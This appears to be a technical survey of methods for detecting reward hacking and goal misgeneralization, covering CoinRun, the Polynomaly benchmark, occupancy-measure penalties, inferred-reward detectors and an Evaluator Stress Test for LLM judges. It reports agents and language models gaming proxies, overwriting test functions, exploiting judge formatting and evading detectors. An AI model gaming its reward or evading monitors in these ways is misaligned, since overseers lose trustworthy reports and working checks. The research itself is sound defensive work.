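In the training levels, an agent whose objective is to get the coin and one whose objective is to go right can behave identically, so no detector that uses only behaviour from those levels can tell them apart. In the new levels, the agent still runs right and jumps over obstacles, so its trigrams would probably be similar to those from training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that missed the coin, reached the right-hand wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent. Jumping is common in a platform game, so this could well be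 a real example of the loop that lowers perplexity.

Even a direct measure of success revealed little about the objective of the agent in *CoinRun*. It collected the coin in 59% of the new levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because a player who crosses the level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

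Changing the training levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in the level.

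More recent work automates the choice of levels. *Regret* is how much less reward an agent earns than the most it could have earned in the same environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if training approximately maximises its average reward, but not if training approximately minimises its worst expected regret. A level with the coin far from the wall may be too rare to affect the average, but it produces high regret in an agent that only runs right. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than varying the levels at random, although they did not always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

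### Testing a guess about the objective

The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between these explanations, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, which fits "move right" and rules out "stop at the wall".

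The same experiment showed that an agent need not have a single objective. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. But the actor kept running past the position the critic rated highest.

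Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether a goal explains an agent's behaviour. They compare how probable the behaviour is under two kinds of model, one consisting of agents that seek various goals and the other of "devices", which are policies that follow fixed rules. In a small grid world, the possible goals were all the squares the agent could reach. One policy walked reliably to the square where the goal had been in training, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that it was a goal-seeking agent. The test gave a probability of 6.7% for another policy, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test can therefore separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but someone must first list the possible goals and estimate how likely each one is. Langosco and colleagues concede that this is hard to do well and that the calculation quickly becomes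 impractical in large environments.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues from difficulties like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems true of the grid-world test, whose result depends on the list of goals. The objection matters less in practice, because a model that fits can still make testable predictions, as "move right" did at the permeable wall.

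*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between treatment A, which works for 60% of ordinary patients, and treatment B, which works for 40%. The system knows these rates exactly and has always preferred A. It is then used on patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well, but under one, A works for 80% of these new patients and B for 20%, while under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. The system's past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it relies on, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

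Bellot and colleagues derive a condition under which an observer can still use an agent's behaviour to rule out, with certainty, some of its decisions in a new situation. The condition is more likely to hold if that situation was common in training. It assumes that the agent is competent and picks what it believes is best, which many agents do not do midway through training.

### Inferring objectives from language models

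*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so settling on one can give false confidence. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a probability distribution over possible rewards. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of completions, one from the original model and one from the trained model. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. It starts with a wide range of possible weights and narrows the range as it processes more pairs.

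For Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the range was much narrower after five rounds of evidence than after one. Yet the inferred reward picked out the trained model's completion about 75% of the time in both cases. A narrow range therefore means there is less uncertainty about the inferred reward, but it doesn't show that the method has found the right objective.

Bou and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which is a reward hack. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works on similar prompts, but weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar ones, where two objectives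 that agreed in training can lead to different behavior, as they did in CoinRun.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison specifically to find reward hacks. They infer a high reward for responses that a model produces much more often after training than before. Unlike perplexity, this measure can detect a common behaviour that training has made even more common. In tests where they knew the real reward, the inferred reward ranked responses similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). They then split the inferred reward into features, such as padding or needless caveats, and looked for those that contributed unusually strongly to the reward of known hacks. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward alone.

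Beigi and colleagues, however, need roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hack to find those features. They acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacks nobody has anticipated. The perplexity detector needs no examples of hacks, but it cannot identify what an agent gained from its unusual behaviour.

### Looking beyond behaviour

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent may fail because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate small mazes and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

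Some of the mazes contained a key that opened nothing. In one set, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a second set, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its moves were optimal 76% of the time, slightly more often than in the same mazes without a key (74%). A detector that checked each move separately would have found nothing wrong in the second set, even though the key was influencing the model's route.

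Arghal and colleagues also trained *probes*, small programs that estimate what information a model's internal activity contains. The probes recovered a map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. When a model walks to the wrong square, its actions alone cannot show whether it has a different objective or has the goal in the wrong place on its map. The probes give some evidence about which. However, the maps were coarse, and the researchers knew the correct position of everything in the maze.

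An agent's training history is another source of evidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames the problem as predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 environments unlike those used in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. Anyone who looked at those levels could have seen, before the agent acted in a new one, that it might have learned to go right.

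## Does comparison with a trusted policy work better?

A detector that counts three-action sequences ignores the situation in which the agent acts. A detector can account for the situation by comparing the agent with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable. Any policy gives a probability for each action in each situation, so the detector can measure how much the two policies' probabilities differ in the situations the suspected agent faces.

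*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, which seems to be the first benchmark for this approach. Its trusted policies earn an acceptable but not excellent amount of true reward without hacking.

### Agents that start to hack as they grow

To test detectors on agents that hack, Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards give the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replace what matters with something related, such as average speed instead of average commute time. One measures speed only near the point where traffic merges.

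Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxies and then measured the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, the agent switched to a different strategy above a certain network size, and its proxy reward jumped while its true reward dropped sharply. They call these shifts *phase transitions*.

One example is the agent that blocks a motorway on-ramp to raise average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Anyone who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have expected better merging.

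Hacking can also appear quickly during training. In *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B earned reward for solving programming problems, but could also overwrite the function that tested its answers. It learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run. Comparison with a fixed trusted policy is attractive in such cases because it doesn't depend on a trend.

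Pan and colleagues also report some hacks that are much less blatant than a parked car. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions imposed before there is any visible sign of infection.

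In the insulin task, what counts as a hack depends on the choice of true objective. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to pay, so health risk was the proxy and cost the true objective. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, so the hack was saving money in ways that harmed health. Comparison with a trusted policy can't settle which objective is right, because whoever approves the policy has already chosen one.

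### Hacking while the two rewards agree

Agents can hack a proxy reward even when it correlates well with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with each of two versions of an agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it earned the most proxy reward, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the episodes. The correlation was lower for the later version but still high, even in several cases where the agent was hacking. It was negative only for the agent that stopped on the ramp.

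This is possible because the correlation describes how episodes of one policy vary, whereas hacking is a difference between policies. Suppose an honest policy earns proxy rewards of 10, 11 and 12 in three episodes, with true rewards of 10, 11 and 12. A hacking policy earns proxy rewards of 20, 21 and 22, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is perfect within each policy, yet the hacking policy earns nearly twice the proxy reward and about a quarter of the true reward. Across all six episodes, the correlation is strongly negative. A detector that relies on the correlation breaking down, like the one Shihab and colleagues built for proxy optimisation, therefore has to include episodes from before the hack began.

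### How Polynomaly's detectors work

Pan and colleagues' detectors do not use the true reward at all. They work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy for several episodes (5 in the traffic tasks and 32 in the pandemic task).
2. At regular intervals, record the probability that the unknown policy gives to each action. The interval is ten steps in traffic and one step in the pandemic.
3. Calculate the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in exactly the same state.
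4. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
5. Combine the distances into one score for the policy, either by taking their mean or by taking their range (the largest minus the smallest).

For the fourth step, they tried two measures of distance. Let P and Q be the two sets of probabilities and M their average. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

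where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much P differs from M. The *Hellinger distance*, in the form they use, is ½ Σ (√P − √Q)². With base-2 logarithms, both measures are 0 when the policies agree completely and 1 when they have no action in common.

In the pandemic task, the agent can tighten the rules, relax them or leave them alone. Suppose that on a given day the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the unknown policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.45 bits and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.33.

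The choice between mean and range determines which departures a detector can see. Here are two invented policies, each compared with the trusted policy in 100 states:

| Unknown policy | Distances | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately different all the time | 0.3 in every state | 0.3 | 0 |
| Very different for a moment | 0.9 in two states, 0 in the other 98 | 0.018 | 0.9 |

The mean dilutes a brief hack, as perplexity does over a long episode. The range misses a policy that differs from the trusted one by the same amount in every state, even if that amount is the maximum. The range also depends on only two states, so one odd but harmless moment can produce a high score.

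### No detector won everywhere

The benchmark has five tasks. These are the AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in too small an area | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
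| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task. The choice between mean and range generally mattered more than the choice of distance, since the two mean detectors had identical scores on three of the five tasks.

The range did best in the pandemic task, perhaps because the hack there consists of a few early decisions to tighten the rules. By the same reasoning, the mean should do well at detecting the agent that stops on the ramp, because a parked car should differ from a merging one for most of the episode. Yet both mean detectors were close to chance. Pan and colleagues do not explain this result, but the trusted policy for that task had only four hidden units, so larger honest networks may have differed from it about as much as the hacking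 ones did.

The scores are also based on very few policies. The pandemic task has 6 × 7 = 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector ranked 19 of them correctly, and the range detector ranked 37 correctly. A standard approximation gives the mean Jensen-Shannon detector's score a standard error of about 0.17, so that detector may be somewhat better or worse than chance. The task at the top of the table has just three acceptable policies, so each is in a third of the pairs.

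Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which in that same task was 0.824 for all three. A detector that flagged all ten policies would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives the same F1 score.

One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out any that seemed ambiguous. This probably makes the test easier than real monitoring, where borderline policies are likely to cause much of the difficulty. Pan and colleagues also relied on knowing the true reward when they chose the trusted policies. They used small or medium-sized networks because their earlier experiments had shown that networks of this size do not hack.

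They released the data and suggested that future detectors could do better, but nobody seems to have published a score for a later detector on Polynomaly. Researchers have reused the simulators instead, including Laidlaw and colleagues, who used three of them. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested a different kind of comparison with language models. They built TRACE, a set of 517 records of programming agents at work, and found that models used as detectors catch more hacks when they can contrast several records than when they judge each one alone.

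### Where the actions lead

Polynomaly's detectors compare actions, but a small difference in actions can lead to very different outcomes. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a car drives along a coastal road beside a cliff. The trusted policy never turns towards the edge, while the unknown policy does so with a probability of 0.5% at each step. The Hellinger distance between their action distributions on the road is only 0.0025. Over 1,000 steps, however, the unknown policy has a 99.3% chance of driving off the cliff, and its car spends an average of about 80% of the episode at the bottom.

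Comparing the two policies' actions at the bottom would not help much either. The trusted policy has never been in that state, so its action probabilities there may be meaningless. If both policies would press the accelerator in a wrecked car, the detector would measure no difference between them.

Conversely, the distance between two policies' actions can be at its maximum even when the outcome is the same. For example, an agent standing against a wall stays where it is whether one policy makes it try to walk into the wall or another makes it do nothing.

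Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Formally,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σₜ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)].

The last factor is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many episodes, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives earlier steps more weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. Counting only states would leave out the harmless difference at the wall.

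In a small tomato-watering game, an agent earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but stepping on a sprinkler makes it perceive every tomato as watered, so it collects proxy reward without watering them. The hacking policy was closer to the trusted policy than the ideal policy was when the comparison used actions. The ideal policy was closer when the comparison used occupancy, because it and the trusted policy both spend most of their time among the tomatoes, while the hacking policy stays at the sprinkler.

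Realistic tasks have too many states to count, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to predict which of the two policies a state and action came from. If it learns this perfectly, its output is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and its average output over the unknown policy's episodes is the KL divergence between the two occupancies.

They use this mainly to constrain training, by subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty for distance from the trusted policy. In the insulin simulator, where a higher reward is better, the trusted policy earned a true reward of about −72,600 and an agent trained without a penalty earned about −599,000. With the best penalty on differences in actions, the agent earned −73,400, no better than the trusted policy. With the best penalty on differences in occupancy, it earned −48,900.

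In an early version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the distances as predictors of hacking. They divided each training run into ten segments and counted a segment as hacking if the agent earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the trusted policy. Across four tasks, occupancy distance had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.79 to 0.98 for action distance. These scores are much better than Polynomaly's, but the two tests are hard to compare. Segments of the same run resemble each other, and in many runs a penalty had kept the agent close to the trusted policy, so the honest policies were probably easier to recognise than honest policies that had developed without one. Using occupancy distance as a stand-alone monitor would go beyond what they did.

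The distinction largely disappears for a chatbot that writes a single response. Each sequence of words leads to its own state, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two KL divergences are equal in this case. The proof does not cover an agent whose environment responds unpredictably.

### What a distance can prove

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward of two policies can't differ by more than the total difference between their occupancy measures. This holds for any true reward in that range, even one that nobody has written down. If the total difference is 0.05, for example, the unknown policy is at most 0.05 worse than the trusted one. A small total difference is therefore good evidence of safety, but a large one proves nothing by itself, because the unknown policy could be much worse or much better.

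Information about the proxy can narrow this down. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the trusted policy. If r is that correlation, their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of the distance between occupancies. It grows quickly when the new policy spends much of its time where the trusted policy rarely goes.

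A given proxy gain is more credible when the new policy behaves more like the trusted one. Suppose that r is 0.6 and the new policy has a proxy gain of 1.8. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least (1.8 − 1.6) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33, so the policy cannot be a hack in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. If χ² is 9, the minimum is (1.8 − 2.4) ÷ 0.6 = −1, so the policy may be a hack or a real improvement.

A detector could use the formula to clear policies only if r were known, and r depends on the true reward. The theorem also assumes that the new policy does nothing that the trusted policy never does. That assumption fails for a car at the bottom of the cliff, and for any agent that has discovered a useful new technique. Comparing actions gives no similar guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for each penalty in a broad family based on action distance, there is an environment where a policy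 improves the penalised proxy reward while its true reward falls.

### Judging single experiences instead

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) replaces the trusted policy with the agent's own earlier preferences. The agent first learns to predict rewards from a set of experiences without hacks. When a new reward differs markedly from the prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it, and scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the method discards the experience.

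In one grid game, the agent should push a box upwards, but pressing a certain tile gives it 5 points. In the version where using the tile repeatedly moves the box down, the method rejected the experience. In a version where the tile doesn't interfere with the box, it accepted every experience, including the unexpected 5 points. It also rejected experiences in which simulated robots triggered a faulty sensor for a bonus. When Opryshko and colleagues instead discarded all surprising rewards, the agent lost useful information and failed to learn the best policy. This suggests that an unexpected reward is worth investigating but isn't enough to show that the agent is exploiting a flaw.

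The extra training made learning 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks. The method also fails if the agent already values the hack. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where circling the lagoon fits the agent's preferences once it has learned that targets are worth points.

### The price of improvement

A policy that is much better than the trusted one must behave differently from it, so a strict threshold on that difference will flag the agents developers want to produce.

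Combining distance with proxy reward does not always solve this. Suppose the trusted, ideal and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 15 and 50, and the ideal and hacking policies are at distances 1 and 3 from the trusted policy. If each policy's score is its proxy reward minus λ times its distance, the ideal policy outscores the trusted policy only if λ is below 5, and outscores the hacking policy only if λ is above 17.5, so no value of λ ranks the ideal policy first.

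Opryshko and colleagues looked for a workable λ in ten training runs of each of four grid games. In one game, where a switch makes worthless rocks appear very valuable, they found none in any run. In another, they found one in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the distance measure and on how they turned the agent's estimates into action probabilities. In a version of the tomato game, they found one in only 0% to 30% of runs, although Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty had worked well in their own version. The two tests used different standards. With the occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues' agent earned a true reward of about 6.9, above the trusted policy's 5.9 but well below the 8.5 earned by an agent trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues counted a λ as workable only if it ranked the ideal policy above both the trusted policy and the hacking policy.

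A small experiment with the word game Wordle shows the same problem in a detector. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a language model that learned to play well served as the trusted policy. Other versions learned to collect points for partly correct letters rather than solve the puzzle quickly. The most deceptive version solved 64.5% of its games, compared with 58% for the trusted policy, but it took more turns and had a lower overall true score.

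The experiment took 2,000 recorded games by the trusted policy and weighted each by how likely another policy was to make the same guesses. If the other policy plays very differently, a handful of games carry almost all the weight. The score was the share of games that still counted effectively, and a score below 0.05 triggered a warning. All three hackers tested this way scored 0.00. An honest policy with slightly different training settings scored 0.64, but the best honest improver scored 0.03, so it would have triggered the warning too.

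A simpler measure, how often a policy chose words that the trusted policy would play only when exploring at random, did separate the hackers from the honest policies. Honest policies chose such words at most 5% of the time, and hackers 15% to 16% of the time. But the experiment used only one training seed, and the hackers had learned from a scripted teacher after seven attempts to make hacking emerge through reinforcement learning failed. It also included no honest policy that consistently preferred different words from the trusted policy, the kind most likely to trigger a false alarm.

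## Can changing the environment expose an exploit?

Researchers can change an agent's environment and check whether its score drops sharply, instead of comparing the agent with a trusted policy. A simulated robot that earns reward by running should still earn most of it on a slightly more slippery floor. If the robot relies on a glitch that launches it across the room, it may lose nearly all its reward after a small change to the simulator's settings.

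Shihab and colleagues call their version of this idea the Evaluator Stress Test, and they also apply it to language models. If a summary's high score disappears when its bullet points become ordinary paragraphs, the score depended on the bullet points.

### A ratio of two score drops

The test makes two kinds of change. One alters features that an agent might exploit but that should not matter to the designers. The other alters what should matter and leaves the exploitable features alone. The test then compares the resulting drops in the proxy score J:

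Δfmt(y) = E[J(y) − J(Tfmt(y))]

Δcnt(y) = E[J(y) − J(Tcnt(y))]

G(y) = Δfmt(y) ÷ (Δfmt(y) + Δcnt(y) + ε)

| Term | For a reinforcement learning agent | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| y | The agent's behaviour | The text it writes |
| J | The reward | The score from a *judge*, usually another language model |
| Tfmt | Changes physics parameters, boundary conditions or observation noise | Turns paragraphs into bullet points, removes headers or changes other formatting |
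| Tcnt | Changes features relevant to the goal | Paraphrases the text or extracts its key information, keeping the format |

E is an average, which for language models covers five altered versions of each kind. The paper gives no value for ε, which is presumably a small constant that prevents division by zero. G should lie between 0 and 1. The test flags outputs above a threshold τ, which Shihab and colleagues set at 0.6 using human-labelled examples.

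The reinforcement learning column is based on a brief description. None of the six detectors behind the paper's reinforcement learning results changes the environment, although the abstract credits the Evaluator Stress Test with those results. The real evidence for the method comes from language models.

### The formula applied to two summaries

Shihab and colleagues give two example summaries that the judge scored almost equally but people did not:

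| Summary | Judge's score | Human score | Δfmt | Δcnt | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive, with many bullet points and headers | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

The first G is 0.08 ÷ 0.23. The second is 0.31 ÷ 0.19, which is outside the stated range. This happened because changing the content raised the score, making Δcnt negative. The test still flags the right summary, but only because Δfmt is large. If Δfmt had been 0.10, the denominator would have been −0.02 and G would have been −5, so the test would have passed it.

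The formula therefore needs a rule for negative values, and the paper does not give one. Replacing them with zero would make G equal to 1 for the gamed summary, while using absolute values would make it 0.72. Both exceed the threshold. With a Δfmt of 0.10, the first rule would still give 1, but the second would give 0.45, which is below the threshold.

Elsewhere in the paper, the signs are reversed. Adding bullet points and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08, which Shihab and colleagues interpret as indicating format exploitation. By their definition, Δfmt is −0.23 and Δcnt is 0.08, so G is 1.53 if negative values are left as they are and 0 if they are set to zero. The result does show that the judge rewards bullet points, but not that the texts were already exploiting this. A text that was exploiting it should lose points when its bullets are removed.

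A ratio also ignores the size of the drops. If an output loses 0.02 when its format changes and 0.01 when its content changes, G is about 0.67 and the test flags it, even though neither change made much difference. Requiring a minimum drop would prevent this, as would a larger ε, since G falls to 0.15 when ε is 0.1.

### A theorem with a missing assumption

Shihab and colleagues also offer a proof that a high G means the proxy score exceeds the true score H, which for a language model is human preference. They assume that a change of format alters H by at most δ, apart from rare failures, and that an automatic audit misclassifies at most a share β of the altered outputs. The theorem states that if G(y) > τ, then

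E[J(y) − H(y)] ≥ τ/(1 − τ) × Δcnt(y) − δ − β × (the largest change in J).

The proof has three steps:

1. If G exceeds τ, then Δfmt > τ/(1 − τ) × (Δcnt + ε). This holds as long as the denominator of G is positive.
2. Changing the format barely affects H, so J(y) − H(y) ≥ J(y) − H(Tfmt(y)) − δ.
3. The right-hand side equals [J(y) − J(Tfmt(y))] + [J(Tfmt(y)) − H(Tfmt(y))] − δ.

The first bracket averages Δfmt, which step 1 bounds from below. The proof then drops the second bracket, which is valid only if that bracket is at least zero on average, meaning the judge scores the reformatted output at least as highly as people do. The stated assumptions do not include this condition.

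A harsh judge is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose it gives a bulleted answer 0.6, the same answer in plain paragraphs 0.3 and a paraphrase 0.5, while people give all three 0.8. Then Δfmt is 0.3, Δcnt is 0.1 and G is 0.75. If the audit has no errors and δ is zero, the theorem implies that the judge's score for the bulleted answer is at least 0.15 above the human score, but it is 0.2 below.

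The first assumption does imply a weaker claim, that the proxy score minus the true score is at least Δfmt − δ higher for the original output than for the reformatted one. In the example, the bullet points raised the judge's score by 0.3 but did not raise the score people gave. That is useful evidence of a flaw in the judge, but it does not show that the judge overrates the answer.

Even with the missing assumption added, the theorem guarantees little. The paper puts δ at up to 0.15, so with τ at 0.6 and a perfect audit, the guaranteed gap is 1.5 × Δcnt − 0.15, which is positive only when Δcnt is above 0.10. For the gamed summary, the guaranteed gap is −0.33, so the theorem is consistent with the judge having underrated that summary. The guarantee is weakest when content contributes least to the score, which is when gaming is most likely.

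The figure of 0.15 is doubtful too. It apparently comes from the audit's requirement that the two texts have a similarity above 0.85, but people can rate similar texts very differently. The audit passed 23 changes (2.6% of the altered outputs) that human raters thought had shifted the meaning.

### Exploits that survive the changes

The test can still be useful without the theorem. Shihab and colleagues combined it with two other detectors for language models, and removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, a larger drop than removing either of the others. When they replaced their format and content changes with new ones, such as reordering sentences, F1 fell only to 0.709. When they trained models to evade the test, its recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%.

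It does much worse on gaming that has nothing to do with format. Shihab and colleagues built 150 examples of each of three such exploits and compared recall:

| Type of gaming | Evaluator Stress Test | Correlation tracker | All three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Flattering agreement with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
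| Made-up citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

A made-up citation is false whether it appears in a paragraph or a bullet point, and a judge that accepts it in one format will probably accept it in the other.

Changing a simulator's physics is a promising way to find glitches, but specification gaming is much more common and usually does not depend on glitches. The boat in CoastRunners exploits the scoring rules, so it would probably keep circling if its engine were slightly weaker. The car that blocks the motorway on-ramp would still block it in a different traffic simulator.

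A tester who already suspected that the agent was exploiting the lagoon could stop the targets there from reappearing. The circling agent would then lose most of its score, while an agent that raced properly would lose little. But the tester has to guess what the exploit depends on.

### What the correlation tracker needs

The second detector in the table checks whether the proxy score still rises and falls with the true score. For reinforcement learning, Shihab and colleagues calculate the correlation between proxy and true reward over windows of 50 time steps. They estimate the expected correlation from early training and raise a flag if the current one is more than 0.5 lower. For example, if the expected correlation is 0.9, they raise a flag when the current one falls below 0.4.

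For language models, the tracker compares a judge model's scores with human scores. When Shihab and colleagues trained models to score well with a GPT-4 judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint (a saved stage of training) to 0.61 at the tenth. The tracker flagged the problem at the fourth checkpoint, after the correlation had dropped by 0.15. Across the experiments, flags came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed the decline in quality.

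The tracker can catch a made-up citation because the human score reflects the deception. But it needs a measurement of the true objective, which for a language model means people have to keep rating outputs. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is hard to apply where people disagree about what the true objective is.

The paper is unclear about how many ratings that takes. Its monitoring protocol requires people to check 100 samples during the first five checkpoints and makes most later checks optional, but the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores can't be recalculated without new human scores. Under the protocol, flags also begin only at the sixth checkpoint, which does not fit the flag at the fourth.

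A correlation describes a group of outputs, so it cannot by itself show which output is gamed. The paper does not explain how the tracker classifies each example. The correlation also stays the same if a hack raises all the judge's scores equally.

### Skill that is merely brittle

A score can collapse after a small change to the environment even though the agent did the original task without using an exploit. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks but almost always failed when the objects were in different positions. *RageVLA* (2026) attributes such failures to models replaying memorised movements. Such a robot has learned very little, but it does move the object to the right place in the original layout.

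Newer models are more robust, but their performance still drops when the environment changes. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds 98.2% of the time in the original setting and 87.8% under a wider range of changes, including different lighting and camera angles.

The Evaluator Stress Test's result for a memorising robot would depend on how the test's designers classify each change. Suppose moving the objects lowers the success rate by 0.9 and changing the friction lowers it by 0.1. If position counts as content and friction as exploitable, G is 0.1. If position counts as one of the "boundary conditions" and the goal-related change lowers the success rate by only 0.1, G is 0.9 and the test raises a false alarm.

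A large drop in score might also mean that the new version is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making Atari games easier. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's position from that paddle. The researchers made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, which shouldn't trouble a player who watches the ball. Across 17 games and about 30 variations, every type of agent they tested did worse overall, while people adapted far better.

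This is good evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts, but not that they hack the reward. An agent that watches its opponent's paddle still wins ordinary Pong by returning the ball, as its designers intended. Its developers would want to know about the weakness, but they should not count it as an exploit.

### Changing one setting at one moment

A more precise test changes only the suspected bug. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that put objects into thin-walled containers. In one episode, a robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket wall, separates them within a single step and throws the can out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark counts this as the robot's failure.

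The tool SimuGuard replays the robot's recorded actions exactly, but limits how fast the engine can separate the object from its surroundings between 0.1 seconds before an error and 0.2 seconds after it. With this limit, 21 of 40 failed episodes with such an error became successes, and 10 of 19 successful episodes with one became failures. The limit changed none of 133 episodes without an error, so the limit itself was probably not responsible for the other changes.

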